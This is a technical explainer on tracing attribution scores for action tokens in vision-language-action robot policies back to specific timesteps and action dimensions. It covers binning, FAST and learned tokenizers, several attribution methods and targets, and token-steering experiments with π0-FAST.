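# Tracing action-token attributions back to timesteps and joints in robot policies

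## Action chunks, action tokens and attribution scores

In robot learning, a policy is a function that maps inputs, usually camera images, joint readings and a written instruction, to motor commands. Many recent policies generate a short sequence of discrete symbols called action tokens, which a separate component, the action decoder or detokenizer, turns into a block of commands. Attribution methods score how much each part of a model's input contributes to a chosen output. A researcher can use these scores to find that one region of the camera image mattered for one action token, but not which moment of the motion or which part of the robot's body the region influenced. To learn that, the researcher has to carry the scores through the action decoder, and how well this works depends on the decoder's design.

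### Policies, chunks and cells

Most policies of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a model that generates actions from visual and linguistic inputs and builds on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. In the open-source model from *OpenVLA* (2024), a typical VLA, a vision encoder converts image patches into feature vectors, a small projector network maps them into the input space of a language model, and the language model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) generates the action one token at a time, as it would text. The survey uses "action token" much more broadly, for plans, code and goal images as well. For attribution through a decoder, the narrower sense matters, in which an action token is a discrete symbol that the policy predicts and that stands for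 part of an encoded block of commands.

Some VLAs don't use discrete action tokens. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT replaced OpenVLA's discrete tokens with continuous actions, and π0.5 has a separate network that generates actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. For these models, an attribution method can target a command directly. *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that generates several candidate motions by flow matching and uses tokens only to rank them. The decoded tokens coarsely approximate the motion that the robot executes, so attributions traced through them would describe that approximation.

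An action chunk is the block of commands that a policy predicts at once. It is a table with H rows, one per timestep, and D columns, one per action dimension. Each entry, the value of one action dimension at one timestep, is a cell. According to *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz et al., 2025), which introduced the tokenizer of that name, predicting chunks makes motion more consistent over time and reduces compounding errors. In the accompanying blog post, Physical Intelligence's *FAST* (2025), chunks range from 3–5 actions for crude systems to 20–50 for dexterous robots with a high control frequency.

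An action dimension does not always correspond to a joint. In *RT-2* (2023), six dimensions specify how far the end effector (the hand or tool at the tip of the arm) should move and rotate, one sets the opening of the gripper, and a further command ends the episode. OpenVLA's training data also use end-effector control. Pertsch and colleagues trained their general-purpose tokenizer on a mixture of joint commands and end-effector commands, the latter given in either a fixed frame or the camera's frame. They also padded every action to 32 dimensions, so some columns control nothing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a controller between the chunk and the motors that computes commands from the selected action and from feedback. Moving the hand one centimetre to the left usually turns several joints at once, by amounts that depend on the arm's current pose. Credit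 for a cell can therefore be traced directly to a joint only if the policy commands joints. Otherwise it can be traced to a direction of hand movement, and tracing it further to joints requires a model of the arm's geometry.

### One token per cell

The simplest way to turn a chunk into tokens is binning. For each action dimension, OpenVLA divides the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training values into 256 equal bins and uses the bin number as the token. An action then becomes a short row of integers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives as an example of RT-2's output.

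A chunk's tokens cover all dimensions of the first timestep, then all dimensions of the second, and so on. With D dimensions per timestep, token n belongs to timestep ⌈n/D⌉ (n divided by D, rounded up), and its place within that timestep gives the dimension. An attribution score for a binned token is therefore a score for one cell, a single dimension at a single timestep. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) uses seven tokens per timestep: three for translation, three for rotation, and one for the gripper. Its fifth token is the second rotation component at the first timestep, and its twelfth is the same component one timestep later.

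The price is length, since binning needs as many tokens as there are cells. Pertsch and colleagues showed the effect on learning with a toy problem in which a small transformer had to predict a smooth curve through four given points. They sampled the same curve at anything from 25 to 800 timesteps. With binned tokens the error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the model merely copied the first value. Neighbouring tokens were so alike that each new one carried almost no information. Their remedy was to compress the chunk first, and their token counts for one-second chunks give an idea of how much address information the compression costs:

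| Dataset | Cells, or binned tokens (timesteps × dimensions) | Cells per FAST token | FAST tokens, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt folding | 50 × 14 = 700 | 13.2 | 53 |
| Table bussing | 20 × 7 = 140 | 5.0 | 28 |
| DROID | 15 × 7 = 105 | 3.6 | 29 |
| BridgeV2 | 5 × 7 = 35 | 1.75 | 20 |

### Codes that compress the whole chunk

Two families of compressing code are in current use. FAST represents the first, with fixed mathematical operations and only one learned part, the vocabulary of the last step. It encodes a chunk as follows:

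1. It rescales each action dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data land on −1 and 1.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each action dimension separately. The transform re-expresses the dimension's values over time as a set of coefficients, each of which is the weight of one cosine pattern running the length of the chunk. Slow cosines capture the overall shape of the motion and fast ones its sharp jumps.
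3. It multiplies every coefficient by a scale factor, 10 in the paper's single-dataset experiments, and rounds to the nearest integer. Most coefficients become zero.
4. It flattens the table of integers into one list, taking the slowest cosine of every dimension first, then the next slowest of every dimension, and so on.
5. It shortens the list by byte-pair encoding, a compression method from language modelling that merges integers which often occur side by side into single tokens. The vocabulary has 1,024 entries.

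The decoder reverses these steps. Physical Intelligence illustrates the encoding with a chunk of five dimensions whose flattened list begins 124, −86, 344, −45, 178, 12, 0, 3, 0, 15. The first five integers are the lowest-frequency coefficients of the five dimensions, and the next five are their second-lowest. Byte-pair encoding then merges 124 and −86 into one token, 344 and −45 into another, and 178, 12 and 0 into a third. The third token contains the lowest-frequency coefficient of dimension five and the second-lowest coefficients of dimensions one and two.

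In the algorithm's second step, the cosine transform runs across timesteps separately for each action dimension, so each coefficient belongs to one dimension and every timestep. The secondary account in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) instead describes the transform as running across the action dimensions at each timestep, which would tie a coefficient to one timestep and many dimensions. Anyone tracing credit on that assumption would get both the timestep and the dimension wrong.

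The second family of tokenizers learns the code. *ActionCodec* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder network maps the chunk to a short series of vectors. A quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry, or codeword, in a learned list of vectors called a codebook. The index of that codeword is the action token. A decoder network rebuilds the chunk from all the codewords together, and training brings the rebuilt chunk closer to the original. *CAP* (2026) freezes the tokenizer after this stage, and the policy learns to predict the indices one after another.

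Designs in this family differ in ways that affect attribution. The tokenizer in *ActionPiece* (2026) compresses an eight-step chunk into 16 tokens by residual quantization, in which each successive codeword corrects the error left by the previous ones, and its decoder produces the whole chunk in one pass. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy that replaced FAST with a learned residual code. The decoder for this code receives the robot's observation as well as the tokens, so the observation can affect the chunk without going through the tokens. The code in *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) has exactly one token per timestep, so token order suggests a timestep, though not an action dimension.

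### How attribution methods assign credit

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) state the attribution problem in general form in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network computes a number F(x) from inputs x₁, …, x_N, and an attribution method gives each input x_i a score R_i for its contribution to F(x). The inputs may be pixels, vectors representing words or image patches, or activations inside the network. F may be the network's score for one action token.

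Contribution usually means contribution relative to something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the reference input x′ the baseline. It stands for the absence of the input, and their examples are a black image for object recognition and a zero vector for text. There is no obvious counterpart for a robot's camera. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, mainly use the average image of a task suite, and check their results with uniform grey, blur and random noise. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the change from the baseline:

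$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Other authors call the same property summation-to-delta or efficiency. It guarantees that the attribution scores add up to the correct total, but not that each score is correct, since a method could move credit from one input to another without changing the total.

The plain **gradient** is the cheapest score:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient-based scores rest on the assumption that the effect of a tiny change in an input represents the effect of a large one. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Gradient-based scores are still common in robotics. For example, *Look Before Acting* (2026) uses them to map which image tokens contribute to a VLA's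 predicted action.

**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the size of the input:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Here the assumption is that F is close to linear all the way from zero to x. The baseline is an implicit zero.

**Integrated gradients** average the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

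In the flat-function example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. Completeness holds for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere. The method assumes that the baseline fairly represents absence and that the network's behaviour is meaningful on the blended inputs along the path. It also satisfies a linearity axiom, under which the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. This is useful when the action decoder is itself a weighted sum.

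**Relevance propagation** starts with the output value and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. In its basic form, unit i in layer l receives

$$r_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} z_{ji'} + b_j + \epsilon_j}\; r_j^{(l+1)}$$

where z_ji is the weighted signal from unit i to unit j in the next layer, b_j is that unit's constant term and ε_j is a small number that prevents division by zero. The assumption is that a unit's relevance divides among its inputs in proportion to the signals they send. The guiding principle is conservation: as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) puts it, the contributions in every layer should sum to the prediction logit, the raw score of the chosen output. Transformers do not respect this automatically. In the vision transformers of *HiLRP* (2026), one published rule for attention layers kept only 0.29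 of the relevance, and a rule that treats the attention weights as fixed kept 0.82. Anyone who plans to pass such scores on through a decoder should add them up first.

**Removal or swapping** replaces an input and measures what happens:

$$R_i = F(x) - F\big(x_{[x_i = x'_i]}\big)$$

The replacement can be a neutral value or, in a swap, a value taken from a different input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods of this type by how they remove an input, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effect. These methods assume that the model processes the altered input normally, so that the change in output reflects the missing information and not an unusual replacement. The choice of model behaviour determines whether the scores can be separated by timestep and action dimension. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026)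 blurs random sets of image regions and scores each region by the squared change in the predicted action. This score is summed over all action dimensions, so the resulting map shows which regions influence the action but cannot separate effects on the gripper from effects on the wrist.

**Shapley values**, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made a standard tool for explaining models, average the effect of adding an input over every possible set of other inputs already present:

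$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S keep their real values. The method assumes that v is meaningful for every subset, including combinations that no camera would record. Three axioms single out this formula only once v is fixed, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of v matters too. The number of orderings grows factorially with N, so practitioners sample them. Kim and Park draw 128 random orderings per task and rerun the robot in simulation as they restore inputs. They assign credit to each type of input during each phase of the task, and their F is task success, so their analysis is much coarser than one at the level of cells.

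These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure slightly different things. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, F = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value and so limits the output. Shapley values give each input ½. Removal gives each input 1, because setting either to zero makes the output zero, so the scores sum to 2 even though the output changes by only 1.

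Attribution methods also disagree on trained policies. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applies a removal method and integrated gradients to four navigation models at 200 decision points, and compares the maps with image regions that people had marked as important. For one model, 66% of the top-scoring 1% of pixels fell inside the marked regions under removal and 52% under integrated gradients. For another, the figures were 48% and 47%. Agreement with human judgement is weak evidence of what a model depended on, but the first model's gap is enough to show that the choice of method changes the map before any decoder is involved.

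### The fifth token

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup, and the image region around the handle has a high score for the fifth token of the chunk. If the policy bins seven-dimensional actions, the region affected the second rotation component of the hand at the first timestep. If the policy uses FAST, the token may resemble the fifth one in Physical Intelligence's illustration, which begins with the second-lowest-frequency coefficient of dimension five. That coefficient changes the dimension's trajectory from the first timestep to the last, and the same token may also carry coefficients of other dimensions. If the code is learned, the decoder network processes the fifth codeword together with all the others, and the codeword can change any dimension at any timestep. The handle's score could be the same in all three cases, so the score alone is not enough to determine which joint the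 handle affected, or when.

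## What a score on an action token measures

When an attribution method gives the cup's handle a score for the fifth token, the score measures the handle's effect on that token's probability, not on the robot's motion. This matters less in a language model, because anyone can read the word that a token stands for. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that tools for interpreting a model's internal features by projecting them onto its vocabulary do not carry over to VLAs, whose outputs belong to a control space. To find out how the handle affected the wrist's motion at the third timestep, a researcher needs the token's value, the values of the tokens it displaced, and the decoder.

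### Probability, token and motion

Let x be the real input and x′ the same input with one image patch replaced by its baseline. The policy gives token k at position n the probability p_n(k | x) and chooses token z_n. The decoder g turns the L chosen tokens into a chunk, and g_{t,d} is its output for the cell at timestep t and action dimension d.

**The effect of an input on a token's probability** is

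$$\log p_n(z_n \mid x) - \log p_n(z_n \mid x')$$

This depends only on the policy. It would be the same if the decoder turned the token into a different motion, or into none.

**The effect of a token on the motion** is

$$g_{t,d}(z_1,\dots,z_n,\dots,z_L) - g_{t,d}(z_1,\dots,z'_n,\dots,z_L)$$

where z′_n is a substitute token. This depends only on the decoder (unless the decoder also receives the observation), so it is the same for every image that leads to the same tokens.

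**The effect of an input on the motion in one cell** is

$$A_{t,d}(x) - A_{t,d}(x')$$

where A(x) is the chunk that the policy produces for input x. A credit map for the patch should contain this quantity, and it depends on a chain of four maps:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{policy}\ }\; p_n \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{selection}\ }\; z_n \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{lookup}\ }\; c_n \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{decoder}\ }\; A_{t,d}$$

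The policy assigns a probability to each possible token, and a selection rule picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one sampled at random according to those probabilities. A lookup then gives the token's value c_n, which may be a bin centre, a coefficient or a codeword. The decoder combines these values into motion.

The decoder's Jacobian entry J_{(t,d),n} is the change in the cell per unit of c_n, so it must be multiplied by a change in that coefficient, but the patch's score is a change in log-probability. Multiplying the score by the Jacobian entry skips selection and lookup, and the product is not in radians or metres per second.

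For a policy that samples its tokens, the skipped part has a simple form if each token stands for one coefficient (FAST's merged tokens often stand for several) and the decoder is linear. The average change in the cell is then

$$\Delta \bar A_{t,d} = \sum_n J_{(t,d),n}\,\Delta \bar c_n, \qquad \Delta \bar c_n = \sum_k v_k\,\Delta p_n(k)$$

where v_k is the value of token k and c̄_n is the expected coefficient, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Since probabilities sum to one, whatever the chosen token gains, the alternatives lose, and the same quantity can be written as

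$$\Delta \bar c_n = \sum_{k \neq z_n} \big(v_{z_n} - v_k\big)\,\big(-\Delta p_n(k)\big)$$

Each alternative token contributes the probability it lost, multiplied by the distance between its value and the chosen token's value. The log-probability score reflects how much probability moved to the chosen token, but not these distances.

### A coefficient of +4

Suppose one coefficient sets how far the wrist swings during the chunk, and the chosen token stands for +4. The token has a probability of 0.6 when the handle is blurred and 0.9 when it is in view. One other token has the remaining probability.

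If the alternative is −4, a swing in the opposite direction, the handle raises the expected coefficient by 2.4, from 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−4) = 0.8 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4) = 3.2. If the alternative is +3, a slightly smaller swing in the same direction, the handle raises it by 0.3, from 3.6 to 3.9. Under greedy decoding the policy outputs +4 in both cases, so the robot moves the same way with and without the handle.

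| Attribution target | Change if the alternative is −4 | Change if the alternative is +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of +4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Logit difference between +4 and the alternative | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Expected coefficient | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Decoded coefficient, greedy | 0 | 0 |

The handle made the policy much more confident about which way to turn the wrist when the alternative was −4, but led to a small adjustment when it was +3. The log-probability gain is ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41 in both cases, so a heatmap of that gain would look the same.

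Gradients differ in the same way. If ℓ_k is the logit of token k, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial \ell_k} = \mathbb{1}[k=z] - p(k), \qquad \frac{\partial \bar c}{\partial \ell_k} = p(k)\,(v_k - \bar c)$$

At the starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the alternative's logit is −0.4, whatever the alternative's value. The gradient of the expected coefficient with respect to the same logit depends on that value. It is −1.92 if the value is −4 and −0.24 if it is +3.

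Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, has the same limitation because it rewards only the exact target token. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) distinguish between how often a policy's tokens differ from the target and how much harm the mismatches do after decoding. Training makes mismatches rarer but does not limit the harm they do. Unless the policy outputs the tokens of the target action or a similar one, the decoded error can be arbitrarily large.

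*CAP* ties each token's probability to the distance between the policy's output vector and that token's codeword. For one quantizer, success on the LIBERO simulation benchmark rose from 51.4% to 74.2% with the same tokenizer. The gains came from wrong tokens being less harmful once decoded, not from higher token accuracy. Such a policy should also put most of its remaining probability on tokens whose codewords lie close together. If similar codewords decode to similar motions, a gain in log-probability will then more often resemble the +3 case.

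### What each target loses

**Log-probability** is the most convenient target. It exists for every policy that generates tokens, has a gradient, and doesn't require a decoder. Its main defect is the one in the example, but the choice of how to combine tokens also matters. Makowski and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the average log-probability of the whole generated sequence, which gives one heatmap for the entire motion. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses separate token probabilities, which for OpenVLA means one per action dimension. For π0-FAST, a VLA that generates FAST tokens, the number of probabilities varies from chunk to chunk, so summing the log-probabilities gives longer sequences larger totals. Averaging them gives a token for a tiny correction the same weight as a token for the main sweep of the arm.

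**Logit difference** compares the chosen token with one named alternative. This is an improvement because a researcher who knows that the alternative to +4 was −4 can relate the score to the gap of 8 between their values. However, the target ignores all other alternatives and doesn't account for how much probability can still shift. With −4 as the alternative, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 moves the probability of +4 from 0.50 to 0.73 and raises the expected coefficient by 1.85. Raising the difference from 5 to 6 raises the expected coefficient by only 0.03.

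The **expected coefficient** has the right units and a gradient, and it fits a linear decoder exactly. The policy may give some probability to tokens that have no numerical value, such as words. For numbers in text, *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) keeps only the tokens that parse as numbers and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The same step works for binned actions.

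The expected coefficient does not show whether the policy favors an intermediate motion or is split between two different ones. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the policy in the example will swing the wrist by +4 or by −4, and never by the expected 0.8. If the two swings are two ways around an obstacle, a swing of 0.8 may hit it. Chen and colleagues argue for using tokens partly because policies trained by regression average over the valid options. An attribution target that averages over them reintroduces this problem and describes a motion the robot would not make. Reporting the variance of the coefficient, or a separate score for each likely value, would reveal the problem.

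**Decoded difference** compares the robot's actual motions with and without the patch, which none of the other three targets does. Under greedy decoding, it is zero unless the patch changes the most probable token. The handle in the example scores zero, although it removed most of the probability of a reversed swing. Another patch that raised the probability of +4 from 0.45 to 0.55, with −4 as the only alternative, would score 8, although the log-probability gain is only 0.20.

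Jin and colleagues found evidence that small internal changes can have large effects in a policy with binned actions. When they replaced OpenVLA's hidden state at layer 16 with a reconstruction that captured 99.9% of its variance, task success fell from 68.0% to zero. Under the same procedure, π0.5, which outputs continuous actions, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer they tried. They attribute OpenVLA's failure to small errors that moved its choices to different bins, causing mistakes that compounded from step to step. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting a bin.

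If the policy samples, the researcher should use the same random draw for both inputs, or chance alone will produce a difference. In the example, a shared draw changes the token 30% of the time, by 8 or by 1 depending on the alternative, so the average change is 2.4 or 0.3, the same as the rise in the expected coefficient. With FAST, the decoded difference may not exist, because altered tokens can expand to the wrong number of coefficients. *ReAT* (2026) reports a check in which 251 of 300 sequences failed to decode for this reason, even though the policy had generated them greedily from unaltered inputs.

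Researchers sometimes define one target and compute another. Zhang and colleagues define their score as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's action distributions with and without an input, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They then compute the squared difference between the predicted actions. The two are proportional if the policy's distribution is a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ² in every direction:

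$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where μ and μ′ are the mean actions. A distribution over tokens is not Gaussian. In the +4 example the KL divergence is 0.23 for both alternatives, while the squared change in the expected coefficient is 5.76 for one and 0.09 for the other, and the squared change in the greedy output is zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a single preferred action, and that it can hide effects when a policy has several.

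The choice of target may also explain part of a disagreement between methods. Makowski and colleagues found that their removal method matched human annotations better than integrated gradients did, and suggested this was because gradients weaken over the long path back to the pixels. But the removal method scored changes in the decoded path (position and heading), while integrated gradients scored log-probability. Because both the method and the target differed, we can't tell which caused the gap. Running the removal method on log-probability as well would help separate their effects.

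Some studies use a fifth target, the policy's error relative to a human demonstration. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) uses it to trace the effect of altered instructions through two VLAs. *ActGaze* (2026) measures how much the error changes when an image region is removed, holding the noise and all other inputs constant, and cautions against reading the result as a physical causal effect. The error doesn't show whether a prediction is too high or too low. If the demonstrated coefficient is +4, predictions of +3 and +5 are equally wrong, so a patch that changes the prediction from +3 to +5 gets a score of zero.

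### A gradient score on the action itself

If a policy outputs continuous actions, a researcher can skip tokens and differentiate the action directly. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for π0.5. Its method modifies the late layers of a VLA during inference to make the actions depend more on the task-relevant object, and the gradient score is one check that this works.

They first average the K actions of the predicted chunk:

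$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k$$

A gradient needs a single number to differentiate, so they project this average onto its own direction:

$$s = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes the software treat the direction as a constant during differentiation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The gradient of s with respect to a pixel is therefore the rate at which the pixel pushes the action further in the direction that the policy has already chosen. Zhao and colleagues take the gradient's magnitude g(p) at each pixel p and calculate the share that falls on the task object:

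$$S_{\mathrm{grad}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \Omega_o} g(p)}{\sum_{p \in \Omega_{\mathrm{img}}} g(p) + \epsilon}$$

where Ω_o is the object's region and Ω_img the whole image. On all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that varies instructions, objects, positions, tasks and surroundings, the share was higher with STAR than without it.

Fixing the direction makes the score easy to interpret and hardly changes the gradient. Apart from ε, s is the length of u. When a unit vector turns slightly, it moves at right angles to itself, so letting the direction vary would add almost nothing to the gradient. The score picks up pixels that change the size of the average action but misses those that change only its direction, such as a patch that diverts the hand to the left without changing its speed.

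The score also doesn't assign credit to individual cells. Averaging over the chunk removes the timing, and the movement of a hand that goes down and comes back up may average to nearly zero. The projection then merges all action dimensions into one number, in which dimensions with large values count for more. Differentiating each cell A_{t,d} separately would preserve both timestep and dimension, but would require many more gradient calculations. Even then, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Wulff and Cangelosi compared gradient estimates with the effects of actually replacing internal activations and found a correlation of 0.946 for the VLA GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5, the model on which Zhao and colleagues computed their score.

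This approach doesn't work directly for a policy that selects tokens greedily. A tiny change in a pixel almost never changes the most probable token, so the gradient of the decoded action is zero nearly everywhere. Replacing each selected coefficient with its expected value gives a usable gradient but reintroduces the averaging problem described above.

### Direct effects and effects through later tokens

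An autoregressive policy generates tokens one at a time, each conditioned on the ones before it. A token therefore affects the motion both directly, when the decoder converts it into motion, and indirectly, by influencing later tokens.

Suppose a researcher replaces token z_n with z′_n. Let z_{<n} and z_{>n} be the original tokens before and after it, and let z′_{>n} be the tokens that the policy generates after the replacement. The **direct effect** on a cell holds all other tokens fixed:

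$$\mathrm{DE}_{t,d} = g_{t,d}(z_{<n}, z'_n, z_{>n}) - g_{t,d}(z_{<n}, z_n, z_{>n})$$

The **total effect** lets the policy generate the rest again:

$$\mathrm{TE}_{t,d} = g_{t,d}(z_{<n}, z'_n, z'_{>n}) - g_{t,d}(z_{<n}, z_n, z_{>n})$$

The **mediated effect** is the difference between them, the part that reaches the cell through later tokens:

$$\mathrm{ME}_{t,d} = \mathrm{TE}_{t,d} - \mathrm{DE}_{t,d} = g_{t,d}(z_{<n}, z'_n, z'_{>n}) - g_{t,d}(z_{<n}, z'_n, z_{>n})$$

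If the policy samples, these become averages over many continuations.

The direct and mediated effects can have opposite signs. If a cell's value is 0.1c₁ + 0.15c₂, changing the first coefficient from −4 to +4 has a direct effect of 0.8. If the policy responds by lowering the second coefficient from 3 to −1, the mediated effect is −0.6, and the cell rises by only 0.2. Projecting the first token through the decoder would give 0.8, which is the correct direct effect but four times the total effect.

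Some policies avoid the problem by design. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT produces all eight actions of a chunk in parallel by applying a small network to the language model's last hidden states. A change to those states affects the actions directly, because there are no later tokens for it to alter.

The handle can also influence the fifth token by two routes: directly, or by changing the first token, which then changes the fifth. Attribution methods usually hold the earlier tokens fixed while scoring a later one, which blocks the second route. Zhang and colleagues build this into their definition to keep earlier deviations from affecting the current step, and Makowski and colleagues keep the generated sequence fixed for integrated gradients. If the handle determined the first token, and the first token almost entirely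 determined the fifth, the handle's score for the fifth token would be close to zero.

For a linear decoder, a full accounting is possible. The change in a cell is the sum over all tokens of

$$\Delta A_{t,d} = \sum_{n=1}^{L} J_{(t,d),n}\left(\Delta c_n^{\text{fixed}} + \Delta c_n^{\text{prefix}}\right)$$

where Δc_n^fixed is the change in coefficient n with the earlier tokens held at their original values, and Δc_n^prefix is the further change that comes from the earlier tokens being different. The decoder projection itself loses nothing here. If the researcher lets the policy generate freely for both inputs and projects every coefficient's change, the sum is the input's total effect. The loss occurs when the scores going into the projection contain only the fixed part, or when the researcher projects one token and takes the result for everything that token did.

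### Steering π0-FAST by replacing tokens

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) reports experiments on what happens when tokens change and the policy completes the sequence. Chan and Kao used π0-FAST on a Franka arm with a gripper, with chunks of H = 10 timesteps and D = 8 action dimensions. The policy was trained on the DROID dataset, and they didn't train it further.

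Token Steering starts from a direction such as left or forward. It converts the direction into a hand velocity, uses the arm's geometry to convert that into joint velocities, extends these over the whole chunk, and encodes the result with FAST. It then copies a few of the resulting tokens into the policy's sequence, filling a window of w tokens that starts at position b (counted from zero). The policy generates all the other tokens, and those after the window are conditioned on the injected ones.

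In the main experiment, four blocks lay to the left, right, front and back of a bowl, and the instruction to pick up "the block" didn't specify which. Chan and Kao injected tokens that encoded a speed of 1 m/s towards one of the blocks. The injection always began at the first token and lasted one second. They counted how often the robot picked up and placed the intended block. For successful trials, they also measured path efficiency, the straight-line distance divided by the distance the hand travelled.

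| Injected tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering rate | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Mean path efficiency | 0.724 | 0.663 | 0.602 | 0.564 |

Choosing among the four blocks at random would be right a quarter of the time, so injecting one token achieved little, while two were enough. Chan and Kao conclude that the first token contained too little information about direction. This makes sense because a sideways hand movement requires several joints to move together, and FAST's first token contains the slowest coefficients of only some of them. Larger windows made the paths less direct, and the arm tended to overshoot the block. Full sequences had between 8 and 36 tokens, including two that mark the end, so six injected tokens could make up most of a short sequence and leave the policy little room to correct it.

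Chan and Kao then kept the window at two tokens and moved its start from position 0 to position 3. The steering rate declined as the window moved later. The robot still picked up a block and put it in the bowl about as reliably as before, but the block was less often the intended one. They attribute the decline to frequency, because FAST puts the lowest-frequency cosines first.

The experiment can't establish this, because FAST places low-frequency tokens early in the sequence. A low-frequency token has a large direct effect on where the hand ends up. An early token also has more opportunity for mediated effects, because the policy chooses more tokens after reading it. Frequency and position would each produce a decline, and moving the window changes both.

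The content of the injected tokens probably changed as well. If the steering command holds the same velocity at every timestep, only its lowest-frequency coefficients are nonzero, because a constant has no higher-frequency components. The first few tokens of the encoded command would then contain all the information about direction, and the later ones would contain mostly zeros. Moving the window would replace a strong command with a weak one. A FAST token's position also doesn't determine which coefficients it encodes. As *OAT* (2026) explains, replacing a token with one that expands to fewer coefficients shifts every later coefficient, so a token copied into the middle of a different sequence may control a different joint.

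One way to isolate the direct effect is to leave out the policy. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) encodes recorded robot motions from the RoboCasa benchmark with FAST, keeps only the first K tokens, and decodes them. The first five tokens were enough for a reasonable reconstruction, which shows that early tokens have large direct effects. These effects could account for some of the decline that Chan and Kao observed, but the test doesn't show how much of the steering came through later tokens. To find out, a researcher could decode each injected window twice, once with the policy's original remaining tokens and once with the regenerated ones, and compare both chunks with the uninjected chunk.

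Other results in the same study suggest that the later tokens matter. Chan and Kao injected two tokens in each of four directions in 20 scenes and measured the entropy of the policy's next choices. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. It was low for the third token, rose sharply for the fourth, and fell again later in the sequence. The injected pair may have nearly determined the third token, but entropy would also be low if that token were predictable without them. From the fourth token on, the policy's choices varied between scenes, even though the injected tokens were the same.

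Steering could also override the policy's own errors. In a task with two kinds of block in two colours, the policy always picked the wrong object for two of the instructions. Injecting tokens towards the right object raised success from 0% to 100% for both instructions, with fewer than 25% of the trajectory's tokens injected. In a study, seven users injected four tokens at a time at a speed of 0.5 m/s. Success at putting a toy banana in a drawer and closing the drawer rose from 10.0% to 72.5%. When the task was to swap two sponges, the average share of the three necessary moves that succeeded rose from 16.7% to 93.8%.

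These outcomes depend on more than one chunk. An injected token can also affect later behaviour by changing the robot's position and the images the policy receives next. None of the formulas above includes this effect, but the steering rates combine it with the direct and mediated effects.

The drawer task shows most clearly what a projection would leave out. Users could only command a fixed speed in a fixed direction, and Chan and Kao expected that sending this command straight to the motors would slam the drawer. They observed that the arm instead moved forward slowly and closed the drawer gently, which they credit to the tokens the policy generated after the injected ones. Projecting the injected tokens through the decoder would recover the user's command but not how the policy softened it.

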